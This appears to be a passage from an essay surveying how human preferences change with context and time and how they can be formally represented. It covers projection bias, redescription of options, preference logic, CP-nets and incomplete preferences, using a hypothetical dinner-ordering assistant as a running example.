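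Later experiments that control for this problem still find that choosing changes preferences, so Brehm seems to have been partly right. Kanwal and Tran report that the effect is most common when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Ratings are also likely to be noisiest in those cases, so experiments without this control will overstate the effect most in the cases where it is most likely to occur.

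Hunger changes what people want within hours, and the change reverses after a meal. It therefore counts as context dependence and not as a lasting preference change. But people often choose food well before they eat it, so they need to predict how hungry they will be. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested how well they do this with 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They said they were giving away free snacks and asked people what they would like in a week's time: an apple, a banana, or something less healthy such as crisps or a Mars bar. Half chose straight after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times, which made four groups of 50. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), give the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack:

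| | Snack arrives late in the afternoon | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose late in the afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch (full) | 56% | 26% |

People planned for their future hunger, choosing unhealthy snacks more often if they expected to be hungry when the snack arrived. But their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices, although it would be gone a week later. With groups this small, the difference between 42% and 26% could be chance on its own, but the difference between 78% and 56% is in the same direction, and the two together are much less likely to be chance. The experiment can't fully separate hunger from other effects of the time of day, since office workers are also more tired late in the afternoon.

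### Forecasting one's own tastes

Loewenstein and colleagues call this pattern projection bias. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate how much. In the simplest version of their model, a person predicts how much she will enjoy something by mixing her future tastes with her present ones:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in her future state + α × utility in her current state

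α ranges from 0, when she predicts perfectly, to 1, when she expects to want exactly what she wants now. The snack experiment gives a rough estimate of α if we treat the percentages as if they were utilities. People who were hungry at both times chose unhealthy snacks 78% of the time, and people who were full at both times did so 26% of the time, a gap of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full would have chosen unhealthy snacks 26% of the time if they had predicted perfectly, but they did so 42% of the time. They were off by 16 of the 52 points, so their α is about 0.3. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry chose unhealthy snacks 56% of the time instead of 78%, so their α is about 0.4.

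This estimate assumes that people who were in the same state both times chose what they would really want. But when the snacks arrived and people could change their minds, they took unhealthy snacks far more often than they had planned. Read and van Leeuwen had expected this too, for a reason unrelated to hunger. People give extra weight to whatever they will enjoy immediately. In their numerical example, a healthy option gives 25 units of utility at first and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives 100 at first and 100 later. Suppose a person counts everything except the present moment at half its value. If she chooses on the spot, the healthy option is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. If she chooses in advance, she halves everything, so the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100, and she takes the healthy one. Her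 choice reverses even though the enjoyment each option gives is the same.

Switches like this are also common outside that experiment. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports another Dutch study, in which about half the participants said they would choose a piece of fruit over a candy bar or waffle. When the snacks arrived a week later, 27% switched to the candy bar or waffle. This is awkward for a dinner assistant, because a diner's morning order and her order at the table can conflict without any lasting change in her tastes, and neither is obviously her real preference.

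Loewenstein and colleagues find the same bias in situations where immediate temptation plays little part. In one experiment, people who had received a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without a mug offered only $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group expected the other to value the mug differently, but predicted only a little over half of the actual difference. In a related experiment, people also underestimated how much they themselves would ask for a mug once they owned it.

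Studies of serious illness provide similar evidence. People who weren't ill predicted that life on dialysis would score 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. The patients might be using the scale differently, calling a day "good" that a healthy person would call poor. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that the gap grew when researchers made the scale more precise, and that healthy people's predictions moved closer to the patients' ratings when they had to think about how people adapt. They acknowledge that noise may be an exception to the rule that people correctly predict the direction of change, since people expect to get used to it but it tends to irritate them more over time.

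In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson claimed that people also underestimate how much they will change over decades. They asked thousands of adults either how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. People were also willing to pay more to see their current favourite band in ten years' time than to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think that they had only just become the person they would always be.

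Both halves of the comparison are open to doubt. People may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his co-authors checked this for personality traits, using a survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart, but for tastes they relied on participants' memories.

The predictions have a subtler problem, because someone can know that her tastes will change without knowing how. Suppose a woman rates jazz at 4 out of 7, and in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or at 6. Her best single guess is still 4, so she predicts no change, although her rating is certain to move by two points. If many people like her answer the survey, they will predict much less change than they experience, even though none of them has made a mistake. People may well be overconfident about their tastes too, and the question about bands suggests that they are, but smaller predicted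 changes are not enough to show it.

The HorizonBench data could provide a better test, since participants forecast their own ratings at every survey and then gave the actual ratings two to twelve weeks later. Li and colleagues note that projection bias predicts forecasts that vary less over time than the ratings people later give. They report no test of this, and nobody else appears to have published one. Even if the forecasts do vary less, noise alone could explain it, because actual ratings include random variation that a sensible forecast leaves out. Events that move most people's ratings in the same direction would provide a more convincing test. Averaging across people would largely cancel out the random variation, so if people still forecast too small a shift, they would be underestimating how much their tastes change.

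## Can context and experience be written into the utility function?

Two choices contradict each other only if they involve the same options, which depends on how the options are defined. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) mentions a consumer who picks hot soup over cold salad in cold weather and the reverse in warm weather. Nobody would call her inconsistent, because she evidently cares about the weather as well as the food. Defenders of utility functions can answer much of the evidence against them in the same way, by arguing that people seem inconsistent because observers describe the options too crudely, and that a fuller description would reveal a stable ranking.

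### The guest who never takes the largest slice

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a medium slice and a small one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. He leaves the large slice on the plate, yet it has reversed his choice between the other two, so no ranking of the three slices fits what he does. (Erna, who left the last apple in the bowl, had a similar reason.)

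The contradiction disappears if we describe each option by both the slice and whether it is the largest on the plate. Suppose the guest values the slices at 3, 2 and 1, and loses 2.5 for the embarrassment of taking the largest.

| On the plate | Large | Medium | Small | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and small | – | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 1 | Small |
| All three | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Medium |

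One function now covers both plates and a third he hasn't seen yet. The third has only a large and a small slice, and he should take the small one (a utility of 1 against 0.5).

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura suggested instead removing the options that good manners forbid from the menu and looking for a consistent ranking of the rest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break the rules. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, though he would leave the last pear. A penalty can allow for such exceptions. If the penalty for taking the largest slice is only 1.5, the guest makes the same choices as before from both plates in the table, but takes the large slice when the only alternative is the small one.

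Sometimes the menu matters because it carries information. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), a customer orders fish instead of steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He thinks only good restaurants serve such things, and he wants steak only from a good restaurant. If a good steak is worth 1 to him, a bad one 0 and fish 0.6, he should switch once he thinks the chance of a good steak is above 60%. His utilities stay the same. He could have learned the same thing from a reliable review, whereas the polite guest's concern can't be described without mentioning the other slices.

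Both repairs work, but only for an observer who knows about the guest's manners or the customer's theory of restaurants. For this reason Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that redescription supports Sen's point instead of answering it. A list of past orders alone wouldn't show a dinner assistant which description to use.

### Which differences may count?

The philosopher John Broome asked in *Weighing Goods* (1991) where this redescribing would end. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If those are two different ways of staying home,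 he has an ordinary ranking of four options, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

However, anyone with cyclic preferences could defend them in a similar way. If people may always split one option into two, transitivity rules out no preferences. Broome therefore proposed two versions of a rule for which splits are legitimate. Under the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but must be indifferent between them when the difference gives no good reason for a preference. If fear of looking cowardly is not a good reason, Maurice's preferences are cyclic again under either version.

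Both versions require a judgment about which reasons are good. That is awkward for anyone who agrees with Hume that preferences need only be consistent with one another and not based on false beliefs. James Dreier tried to avoid making this judgment by asking what Maurice himself cares about. Maurice's preferences are in order if he prefers mountaineering to staying home because of how the two compare, but not if he just hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rank "home, when the alternative was Rome" above mountaineering, but no one could ever offer him that choice.

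Mamou objects that splitting the home option captures only reasons that concern home. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice, but because visiting Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Splitting the home option would miss her reason, since it concerns Rome. To avoid missing anything, she would have to examine every option against every alternative, including many combinations that could never occur. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the person, and does not address whether that description is legitimate.

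Dreier's question is still more useful than Broome's for an assistant trying to learn what somebody prefers. The cake guest cares about his rule, even if it is silly and he has no good reason to follow it, so an assistant that dismissed it as silly would order him the wrong dessert. Broome's rules are better suited to deciding whether he ought to have the preference.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

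Preferences that change over time need a different treatment, because the menu may be the same on both occasions. Two economists, Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to treat tastes as stable over the years and similar from person to person. In their theory, people don't value concert tickets or records for themselves. They combine them with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. Listening improves the skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of capital, so an hour of music yields more enjoyment later on:

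enjoyment of music = f(time spent listening, skill)

skill = h(past enjoyment of music, education)

Suppose an hour of music gives a novice 1 unit of enjoyment and a practised listener 3, while an hour of anything else gives either of them 2. The novice spends her evening on something else. A year later, after more practice, she puts on a record. Her underlying ranking hasn't changed, because she always preferred more enjoyment to less, although an observer would say that she has acquired a taste for music. She listens to more music because a unit of enjoyment from it now takes her 20 minutes instead of an hour, while a unit from anything else still takes 30 minutes.

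The theory also predicts who will take up music. If a novice needs ten hours of listening to become practised, she ends those hours 10 units worse off, then gains 1 unit for every further hour of music. She is therefore better off taking up music if she has more than 20 hours of leisure ahead of her. Stigler and Becker use the same reasoning to explain why a lasting change in the world, such as economic development, alters the habits of the young more than those of the old. Older people have less time to make up for the initial loss from learning something new, so we needn't assume that they are more stubborn.

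In the theory, past heroin use reduces the euphoria that a given dose produces, whereas practice increases the enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker argue that people keep increasing the dose if their demand for euphoria responds little to its cost. They conclude that a tax would reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly, but would reduce consumption of something like music a good deal. A strength of the theory is that it makes predictions like these, which could turn out false.

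But the theory allows skill to rise or fall with experience, and nobody observes skill directly. If a diner likes curry more after a month of eating it, the theory can say her curry skill has grown, and if she is sick of curry, that it has shrunk. An opinion piece in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes in taste out of existence. They partly anticipated this objection, calling their hypothesis trivial in one sense because it only amounts to applying economists' usual reasoning as widely as possible. They ask to be judged by whether it produces more useful explanations than the alternative. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

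Music is a good case by Stigler and Becker's own standard, because one can check a listener's skill without looking at how she spends her evenings, for example by testing whether she can follow a fugue or tell two performances apart. It's harder to say what skill Pliner's students acquired when they came to like unfamiliar fruit juices. Advertising fits even less well. Stigler and Becker say that an advertisement makes a consumer believe, correctly or not, that she gets more of what she wants from the product, which lowers its effective price. Their account therefore treats a diner who has learned to appreciate curry the same way as one who has been misled by an advert, even though only the second would change her mind on learning the facts.

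### When different things start to matter

People can also change what they choose without becoming better at enjoying it. Philip Pettit, whose work Mamou discusses, held that people are moved by the properties of an option rather than by the option as a whole. A man may want to go to the cinema tonight because of the film, but also not want to go because it would disappoint his mother. His choice depends on which of these matters more to him, or on whether he thinks of his mother at all.

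Franz Dietrich and Christian List formalized this idea in 2013. In their model, each option has many properties, but only some motivate a person at a given time. She ranks the options by their motivating properties, using a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. For example, a diner might rank "healthy" above "spicy", and either of them above having neither property. As long as only spiciness motivates her, she prefers curry to salad. After a visit to the doctor, health starts to motivate her too, and she prefers salad to curry. Her preference can change this way even if she already knew that salad was healthier, and her ranking of combinations stays the same.

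The model requires her to be indifferent between two dishes that have the same motivating properties. If a new property starts to matter to her, her ranking of any two dishes that both lack it must also stay the same. So if neither pizza nor burgers are healthy, the visit to the doctor shouldn't change which of them she prefers. Dietrich and List show that, given enough variety in what might motivate her, conditions like these are enough for a fixed ranking of properties to explain her preferences. If she does switch from pizza to burgers, someone could still make the model fit by adding another property, such as greasiness, but this is only convincing if there is separate evidence that greasiness has begun to bother her.

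In later work, Dietrich and List distinguish two ways in which context can affect a choice. It can be part of what the person cares about, as when the cake guest avoids the largest slice, or it can change which properties she pays attention to. The diner doesn't care about the second, worse pasta on the menu, but seeing it may draw her attention to the price and delivery time of the first. Although both choices depend on the menu, the assistant has reason to treat them differently, because the guest would insist on his rule if someone pointed it out, while the diner might be annoyed to learn what had swayed her.

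### Experiences nobody can value in advance

All these methods assume that a person can put a value on an option once she has a full description of it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that for some experiences she can't. Someone who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, doesn't know what it tastes like and can't learn this from a description, so she can't value it by imagining how she would like it. Becoming a parent is a bigger problem, because it may also change what she cares about. Paul allows that such choices can still be rational, since a person can try durian in order to find out what it is like. But according to Paul, she can't choose in the usual way, by comparing how the experiences would be for her.

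One reply is that she can ask people who have had the experience. Healthy people seem to have misjudged life on dialysis, for example, and would probably have done better to ask patients than to imagine it. She does not need to compare her enjoyment with anybody else's to learn from what they say. She can ask people who know both foods whether they would choose durian or curry, and look for people whose other preferences resemble hers. Paul would answer that a woman who has a child because of survey results has set aside her own view of what her life should be like. This is a serious worry about parenthood, but a much weaker one about trying a fruit.

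Richard Pettigrew has developed another reply, which treats the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. On the diner's scale, curry is worth 1, pasta 0.7 and salad 0. If there is a 60% chance that durian would be worth 2 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −1, its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which is better than pasta and worse than curry. She may still want to try it, because if she loves it she can have it again. Choosing durian over curry lowers tonight's expected utility by 0.2, but her expected gain at each later dinner where she could order it is 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.6.

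The 60% and the 2 will usually come from other people's reports or her own record with strange foods, so the second reply also depends partly on testimony. I see no reason why such evidence wouldn't be enough for experiences that don't change her other preferences. If the experience changes the preferences by which she would judge it, someone also has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count, and more information about the experience wouldn't settle that.

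### The price of a perfect fit

We can keep adding details to the description of an option. If we describe each dish together with the whole menu it came from, "pasta from a menu of two" and "pasta from a menu of three" are different options, and a person can rank them however she likes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that under this description nobody's choices could violate any of the standard consistency conditions. We can give whatever she picks from each menu a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. If she later picks something different from the same menu, we can add the date to each description. The resulting function fits all her past choices, but we could have fitted the opposite choices equally well. It also makes no prediction about what she will choose next, because a new date makes every option a new one.

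Even a modest amount of context greatly increases the number of comparisons the assistant has to learn. Ten dishes give 45 pairs to compare. Ten yes-or-no features of the situation, such as whether it is raining or whether she is eating alone, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts. If her preferences might be different in each, the assistant has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 comparisons to learn, which would take 126 years at one a night. If her preferences within each context are transitive, 22 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to rank the ten dishes, but 22 × 1,024 comparisons would still take over 60 years.

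The assistant can learn faster only if it assumes that her choices in one context are evidence about her choices in others. For instance, it could assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to each dish's score, so that rain always makes soup more attractive by the same amount. Then it needs only 110 numbers (ten basic scores and a hundred adjustments). In Srivastava and Schrater's model, a past menu is informative about the present one only if the two share a dish. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, rain might make her want soup only when she is alone. But the assistant could detect the mistake from her orders, which would be impossible with a function that has a separate score for every occasion.

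The forum post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes its author's desire for oranges if, and only if, he has been eating apples all week. We could record this as a separate preference for every day of the year, or we could add what he has eaten lately to the description and predict his choices for years to come. One commenter on the post suspects that many people also have a strong wish to follow their "illegible whims", which no rule of this kind would capture.

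A redescription explains a choice when there is other evidence for it and it predicts what the person would do elsewhere. The polite guest's rule meets both conditions, because he can tell us about it and it predicts what he'll do with plates he has never seen. The explanation for the man in the restaurant does too, since it predicts that he should order the steak after reading a good review even if there are no snails on the menu. The decoy effect could be explained in the same way if the worse pasta convinces the diner that the first one is good value. In that case, the effect should shrink if she already knows what pasta costs in her area. If it doesn't, she wasn't learning anything from the decoy.

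Tversky's students are a harder case because we can predict their cycles very well. But the student who described his rule gave no sign of caring which other gamble was on offer, so it would be wrong to say he prefers "gamble a, when the alternative is b". Redescribing the gambles this way only relabels choices that his rule already explains. People who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other are a similar case. We could say they value "the big-prize bet, while naming a price" more than "the big-prize bet, while choosing", but they would play the same bet either way, and there is no evidence that they want one more than the other.

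None of this can prove that someone is inconsistent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that when a person's choices break a consistency rule, either she is incoherent or the observer has left out something she cares about. The observer can say only that her choices are incoherent if his account of her concerns is correct and complete. They also reject the opposite assumption, that there must always be a hidden concern to find.

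A description can also predict choices well without showing what the assistant should aim for. Suppose the assistant notices that the diner orders the expensive pasta whenever a worse pasta is listed beside it. It should use that pattern to forecast her orders, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she likes having the worse pasta on the menu and to add one for her benefit.

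## Can some wants be deduced from others?

The complaint that human wants are "not consistent under logic" can mean that they break the ordering axioms, as cyclic preferences do, or that they don't follow from one another the way statements do. If it is raining and it is cold, then it is raining and cold. But a diner who likes curry and likes ice cream may not like curry ice cream. Her preferences may still be complete and transitive, but an assistant that has heard only some of them will have difficulty working out the rest.

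### Where ordinary inferences break down

Suppose the diner has flu and wants a cure. Being cured entails having been ill, but she doesn't want to have been ill. One utility function can represent both attitudes. Say staying healthy is worth 10 to her, falling ill and being cured 8, and falling ill without a cure 2. She wants the cure because 8 is more than 2, and wishes she had stayed healthy because 10 is more than 8.

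Wanting something means comparing what happens if you get it with what would happen otherwise, and "otherwise" differs between the two cases. Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein built a logic on this idea in 2012. They compare situations that are as close as possible to the real one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). For someone who already has flu, the closest situation with a cure and the closest one without a cure both include the flu.

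Inferences with "and" fail too. The diner would like wine with dinner, and she would like to drive home. Her utilities might be:

| | Drives home | Takes a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks wine | −10 | 6 |
| Drinks no wine | 7 | 4 |

Someone can want each of two things without wanting them together. Suppose a woman wants wine if she is taking a taxi (she rates this 6, against 4 for a taxi without wine) and wants to drive if she hasn't been drinking (7, against 4 for the taxi), but rates drinking and driving the worst of the four options. People leave out conditions like these because they expect the listener to know them. The reverse inference, from wanting two things together to wanting each alone, can also fail, since someone who wants curry with rice may not want the rice on its own.

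The word "or" causes a different problem. If there is a painting on the wall, then the statement "there is a painting on the wall or somebody has harmed a puppy" is also true. But the diner, who wants a painting for her office, doesn't want "a painting or a harmed puppy". An assistant that accepted this as her goal could achieve it by harming a puppy. The philosopher Alf Ross raised the same puzzle about commands in 1941, using the example that an order to post a letter doesn't seem to imply an order to post it or burn it.

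Logicians have proposed special rules for preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences warns that some are controversial. Under one rule, anyone who finds "A or B" at least as good as C must also find both A and B at least as good as C. This is reasonable if, say, a restaurant's kitchen decides which dish to send. But if the diner decides, she may gladly swap a salad for "curry or cold porridge" even if she likes porridge less than salad, because she can take the curry.

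### Wanting a painting and wanting a bare wall

Suppose the diner wants a painting because the wall looks drab, and also wants no painting because she works better facing a bare wall. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, and these two wants seem to lead to one:

1. She wants a painting.
2. So she wants a painting or she wants a harmed puppy. (This is a harmless statement about her, true because its first half is true.)
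3. She wants there to be no painting, so it is not the case that she wants a painting.
4. From 2 and 3, she wants a harmed puppy.

One proposal is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. In the philosopher Graham Priest's version, a statement can be both true and false. If "she wants a painting" is both, its truth makes line 2 true, and its falsity makes the conclusion of line 3 true. "She wants a harmed puppy" can still be only false, so line 4 doesn't follow. The step to line 4 remains reliable when her wants don't conflict.

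Rejecting line 3 seems simpler. She has a reason to hang a painting and a reason not to, and having one doesn't show that she lacks the other. If "wants" means "prefers, all things considered", line 3 is correct, but then the example describes her wrongly, because she hasn't made up her mind. A paraconsistent logic would be needed only to describe someone who, all things considered, preferred each option to the other at the same time, and it is hard to say how that person would differ from someone undecided.

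### Other things being equal

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed one of the first complete systems of preference logic in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). A statement like "She prefers a dog to a cat" is ambiguous because it leaves open what she thinks about having both. On von Wright's reading, it means she prefers having a dog and no cat to having a cat and no dog. If she has both, she would rather give up the cat than the dog, and if she has neither, she would rather get a dog than a cat. If she has only one of them, she would swap a cat for a dog but not the reverse.

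His system also includes asymmetry (nobody prefers both A to B and B to A), transitivity, a rule for splitting up preferences that involve "or", and a principle called amplification. Under amplification, someone who prefers A to B must do so whether any unrelated fact is true in both cases or false in both. This is the "other things being equal" clause. A diner who prefers white wine to red, other things being equal, must prefer it on both rainy and dry days.

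With this clause, some wants do follow from others. Suppose that, other things being equal, the diner prefers rice to no rice and prefers no peanuts to peanuts. We can prove that she prefers rice to peanuts:

1. She prefers rice without peanuts to having neither, because she wants rice and there are no peanuts either way.
2. She prefers having neither to peanuts without rice, because she dislikes peanuts and there is no rice either way.
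3. By transitivity, she prefers rice without peanuts to peanuts without rice.

The clause also makes the inference about wine and driving valid. If she prefers wine to no wine whether or not she drives, and prefers driving to a taxi whether or not she drinks, then doing both must be the best of the four outcomes. But the diner doesn't have these preferences, because each of her wants is conditional.

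So the clause makes inferences valid by making their premises much harder to satisfy. With ten unrelated yes-or-no facts to hold fixed, a single preference covers 1,024 comparisons, and one exception makes it false. Taken literally, the clause requires holding every other fact in the world fixed.

In practice, people who state a preference are comparing options that are otherwise similar. When Sven Ove Hansson told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one, he meant a round table of about the same height, wood and price. In his 1996 paper *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, he proposed comparing descriptions that cover everything relevant to the choice, instead of descriptions of entire possible worlds. *Everything else being equal* (2009), by Van Benthem, Girard and Roy, has the logician list which facts must match and compare only situations that agree on all of them.

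A preference that holds "other things being equal" differs from one that holds "other things being normal". Suppose a man prefers red wine to white, and somebody has poisoned both bottles. If his preference holds whenever other things are equal, he should still prefer the red. If it holds only when things are normal, it doesn't apply. An AI assistant has to know which he meant, but he usually won't have thought about it.

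Von Wright also separated tastes from preferences that rest on reasons, such as preferring claret to hock for one's health. Liu notes in *Von Wright's “The Logic of Preference” revisited* (2010) that von Wright asked how reasons support preferences and how preferences change, but didn't explore either question thoroughly.

In a system that Liu developed with Dick de Jongh, preferences follow from a person's priorities and beliefs. For example, Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than neighbourhood. She believes that one flat is cheap but in a bad area. She believes that another is in a good area, but she doesn't know its price, so she prefers the first. If she learns that the second is cheap too, she will prefer it, even though her priorities haven't changed. This kind of derivation doesn't work for a preference like a taste for claret, which doesn't rest on further reasons.

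### Fish, meat and wine

In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) used the "other things being equal" clause to help people describe their preferences to a computer. For each feature of an outcome, the person names the other features that affect which of its values she prefers. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of the other features' values. The result is a conditional preference network, or CP-net.

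Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, whatever the wine. She prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. If we change one feature at a time and hold the other fixed, we get:

- Fish-white is better than fish-red, because she prefers white with fish.
- Meat-red is better than meat-white, because she prefers red with meat.
- Fish-white is better than meat-white, and fish-red is better than meat-red, because she prefers fish with either wine.

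Only one ranking fits all of this:

fish-white > fish-red > meat-red > meat-white

Three statements were enough to rank all four dinners. They imply that she prefers fish with the wrong wine to meat with the right one, even though she never directly weighed the choice of dish against the choice of wine. This follows because "fish, whatever the wine" also covers red wine, so fish with red ranks above meat with red. If she would rather have meat when only red is left, she was wrong to say "whatever the wine", and the assistant can ask her to correct it.

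Finding the best dinner takes little work. The assistant starts with the features that don't depend on anything else, picks the best value for each, then moves on to the features that depend on them. If the restaurant has run out of white wine, the assistant treats red as fixed and orders fish. CP-nets can also be compact. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible outcomes, but if each feature after the first depends only on the one before it, the person needs to give only 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 rankings.

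A network may still leave some outcomes unranked. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course. She wants fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish, and she wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These preferences settle 27 of the 28 comparisons among the eight possible dinners. They don't settle whether she would prefer meat with vegetable soup and white wine or fish with vegetable soup and red wine. Her statements imply that the main course matters more than the soup and the soup more than the wine, but not whether having both the wrong soup and the wrong wine is worse than having the wrong main course.

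Now suppose that the first diner's choice of dish also depends on the wine. If she only wants them to match, she prefers fish if the wine is white and meat if it is red. These preferences are consistent. She prefers either matching dinner to either mismatched one, and the network doesn't rank the two matching dinners against each other.

But suppose she finds meat with red wine too heavy and fish with white wine too bland, so she prefers fish when the wine is red and meat when the wine is white. She still prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Then fish-white beats fish-red, fish-red beats meat-red, meat-red beats meat-white, and meat-white beats fish-white. No ranking of the four meals fits these preferences. An assistant that started with fish and white wine and made one improvement at a time would switch to meat, then to red wine, then to fish, and then back to white wine,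 returning to the original meal.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the dependencies don't form a loop, and the person ranks the values of each feature without ties, at least one ranking fits the network. They found it hard to think of sensible networks with loops, because a loop implies that all the features in it are equally important. A person can remove a loop between dish and wine by treating them as a single feature, "the meal", but then has to compare whole meals.

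Ties can cause a contradiction even without a loop. Suppose the diner says she doesn't mind whether she has fish or meat, as long as the wine goes with it. If "doesn't mind" means that she is indifferent when other things are equal, then fish with white wine is exactly as good as meat with white, and fish with red is as good as meat with red. Since she prefers white with fish, she would also have to prefer white with meat, but she prefers red with meat. She probably means that fish with white and meat with red are equally good. A person can therefore describe sensible preferences in ordinary English and still produce an inconsistent network.

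### When neither option is better

An assistant may be unable to rank two options for a person because she hasn't told it enough, or because she has no preference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. The first kind has a single right answer, which she could find by thinking harder or learning more. She could fill the second kind in several ways. She can't fill the third kind at all, and a choice between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances may be an example.

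Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell gaps in preferences from ties, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman can become a lawyer or play the clarinet in an orchestra, and prefers neither job to the other. If the jobs were tied, any improvement to one would make her prefer it. Now suppose the law firm offers $500 more. She prefers this to the firm's first offer, but still has no preference between it and the orchestra. The original jobs were therefore not tied, and her preferences have a gap.

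She may be unable to detect small differences in value, like the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single grain of sugar. Everything she has said would fit if she valued the first law offer at 50, the better one at 51.2 and the orchestra at 50.5, and noticed only differences of more than 1. But if the firm raises its offer by another $500 and she notices that improvement too, her highest and lowest law offers are more than 2 apart, so the orchestra can't be within 1 of both. If she still has no preference between the orchestra and any of the law offers, no single scale with a fixed threshold can describe her. This argument works less well against the suggestion that she does prefer one job but hasn't yet worked out which.

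A set of utility functions can represent this kind of gap. She counts as preferring one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher number.

| | Function that favours money | Function that favours music |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 6 | 3 |
| Lawyer with $500 more | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Clarinettist | 4 | 8 |

Both functions rank the better-paid law job above the original one, but they differ on whether either law job ranks above the orchestra. If we kept only one function, we would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly broad conditions, we can recover a person's incomplete preferences from the set of all functions consistent with them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems model incomplete preferences with CP-nets, or with utilities that consist of several numbers or a range.

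However, a set of functions can't represent a cycle, just as a single function can't. The table could also describe an assistant that doesn't know which of two functions is the woman's. Asking her would help then, but not if there is a real gap in her preferences, because she would have no answer to give.

### Whose taste, and when

An assistant has to turn what people say about food into statements that are true or false before it can use any of these tools. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, explains why this is difficult. John says the chili is tasty, and Mary replies, "No, the chili is not tasty." If "tasty" meant "tasty to me", her "no" would be as odd as answering "I'm a doctor" with "No, I'm not a doctor." If it meant "tasty to most people", a survey could prove her wrong.

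Lasersohn's solution is that John asserts and Mary denies the same claim, which is true or false only relative to a person, a time and a possible world. Two claims contradict each other if no combination of person, time and world makes both true. So John and Mary contradict each other, even though what each says is true relative to the person saying it.

The same applies to one person at two times. "Olives are tasty" may be false relative to the diner in January and true relative to her in May. Her two statements look contradictory unless the assistant stores their dates, which show that her taste changed. But if she says in January that the chili contained pork and in May that it never did, recording her name and the dates doesn't resolve the contradiction. Whether the chili contained pork doesn't depend on who is judging or when, so she was wrong at least once.

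People sometimes describe someone else's tastes without saying so. In one of Lasersohn's examples, a father describing his two-year-old's trip to an amusement park says that the merry-go-round was fun, meaning fun for the child. Similarly, a mother who tells the assistant that "the noodles were lovely but the curry was too spicy" may be talking about her son's dinner. If so, the assistant would be wrong to stop ordering curry for her.

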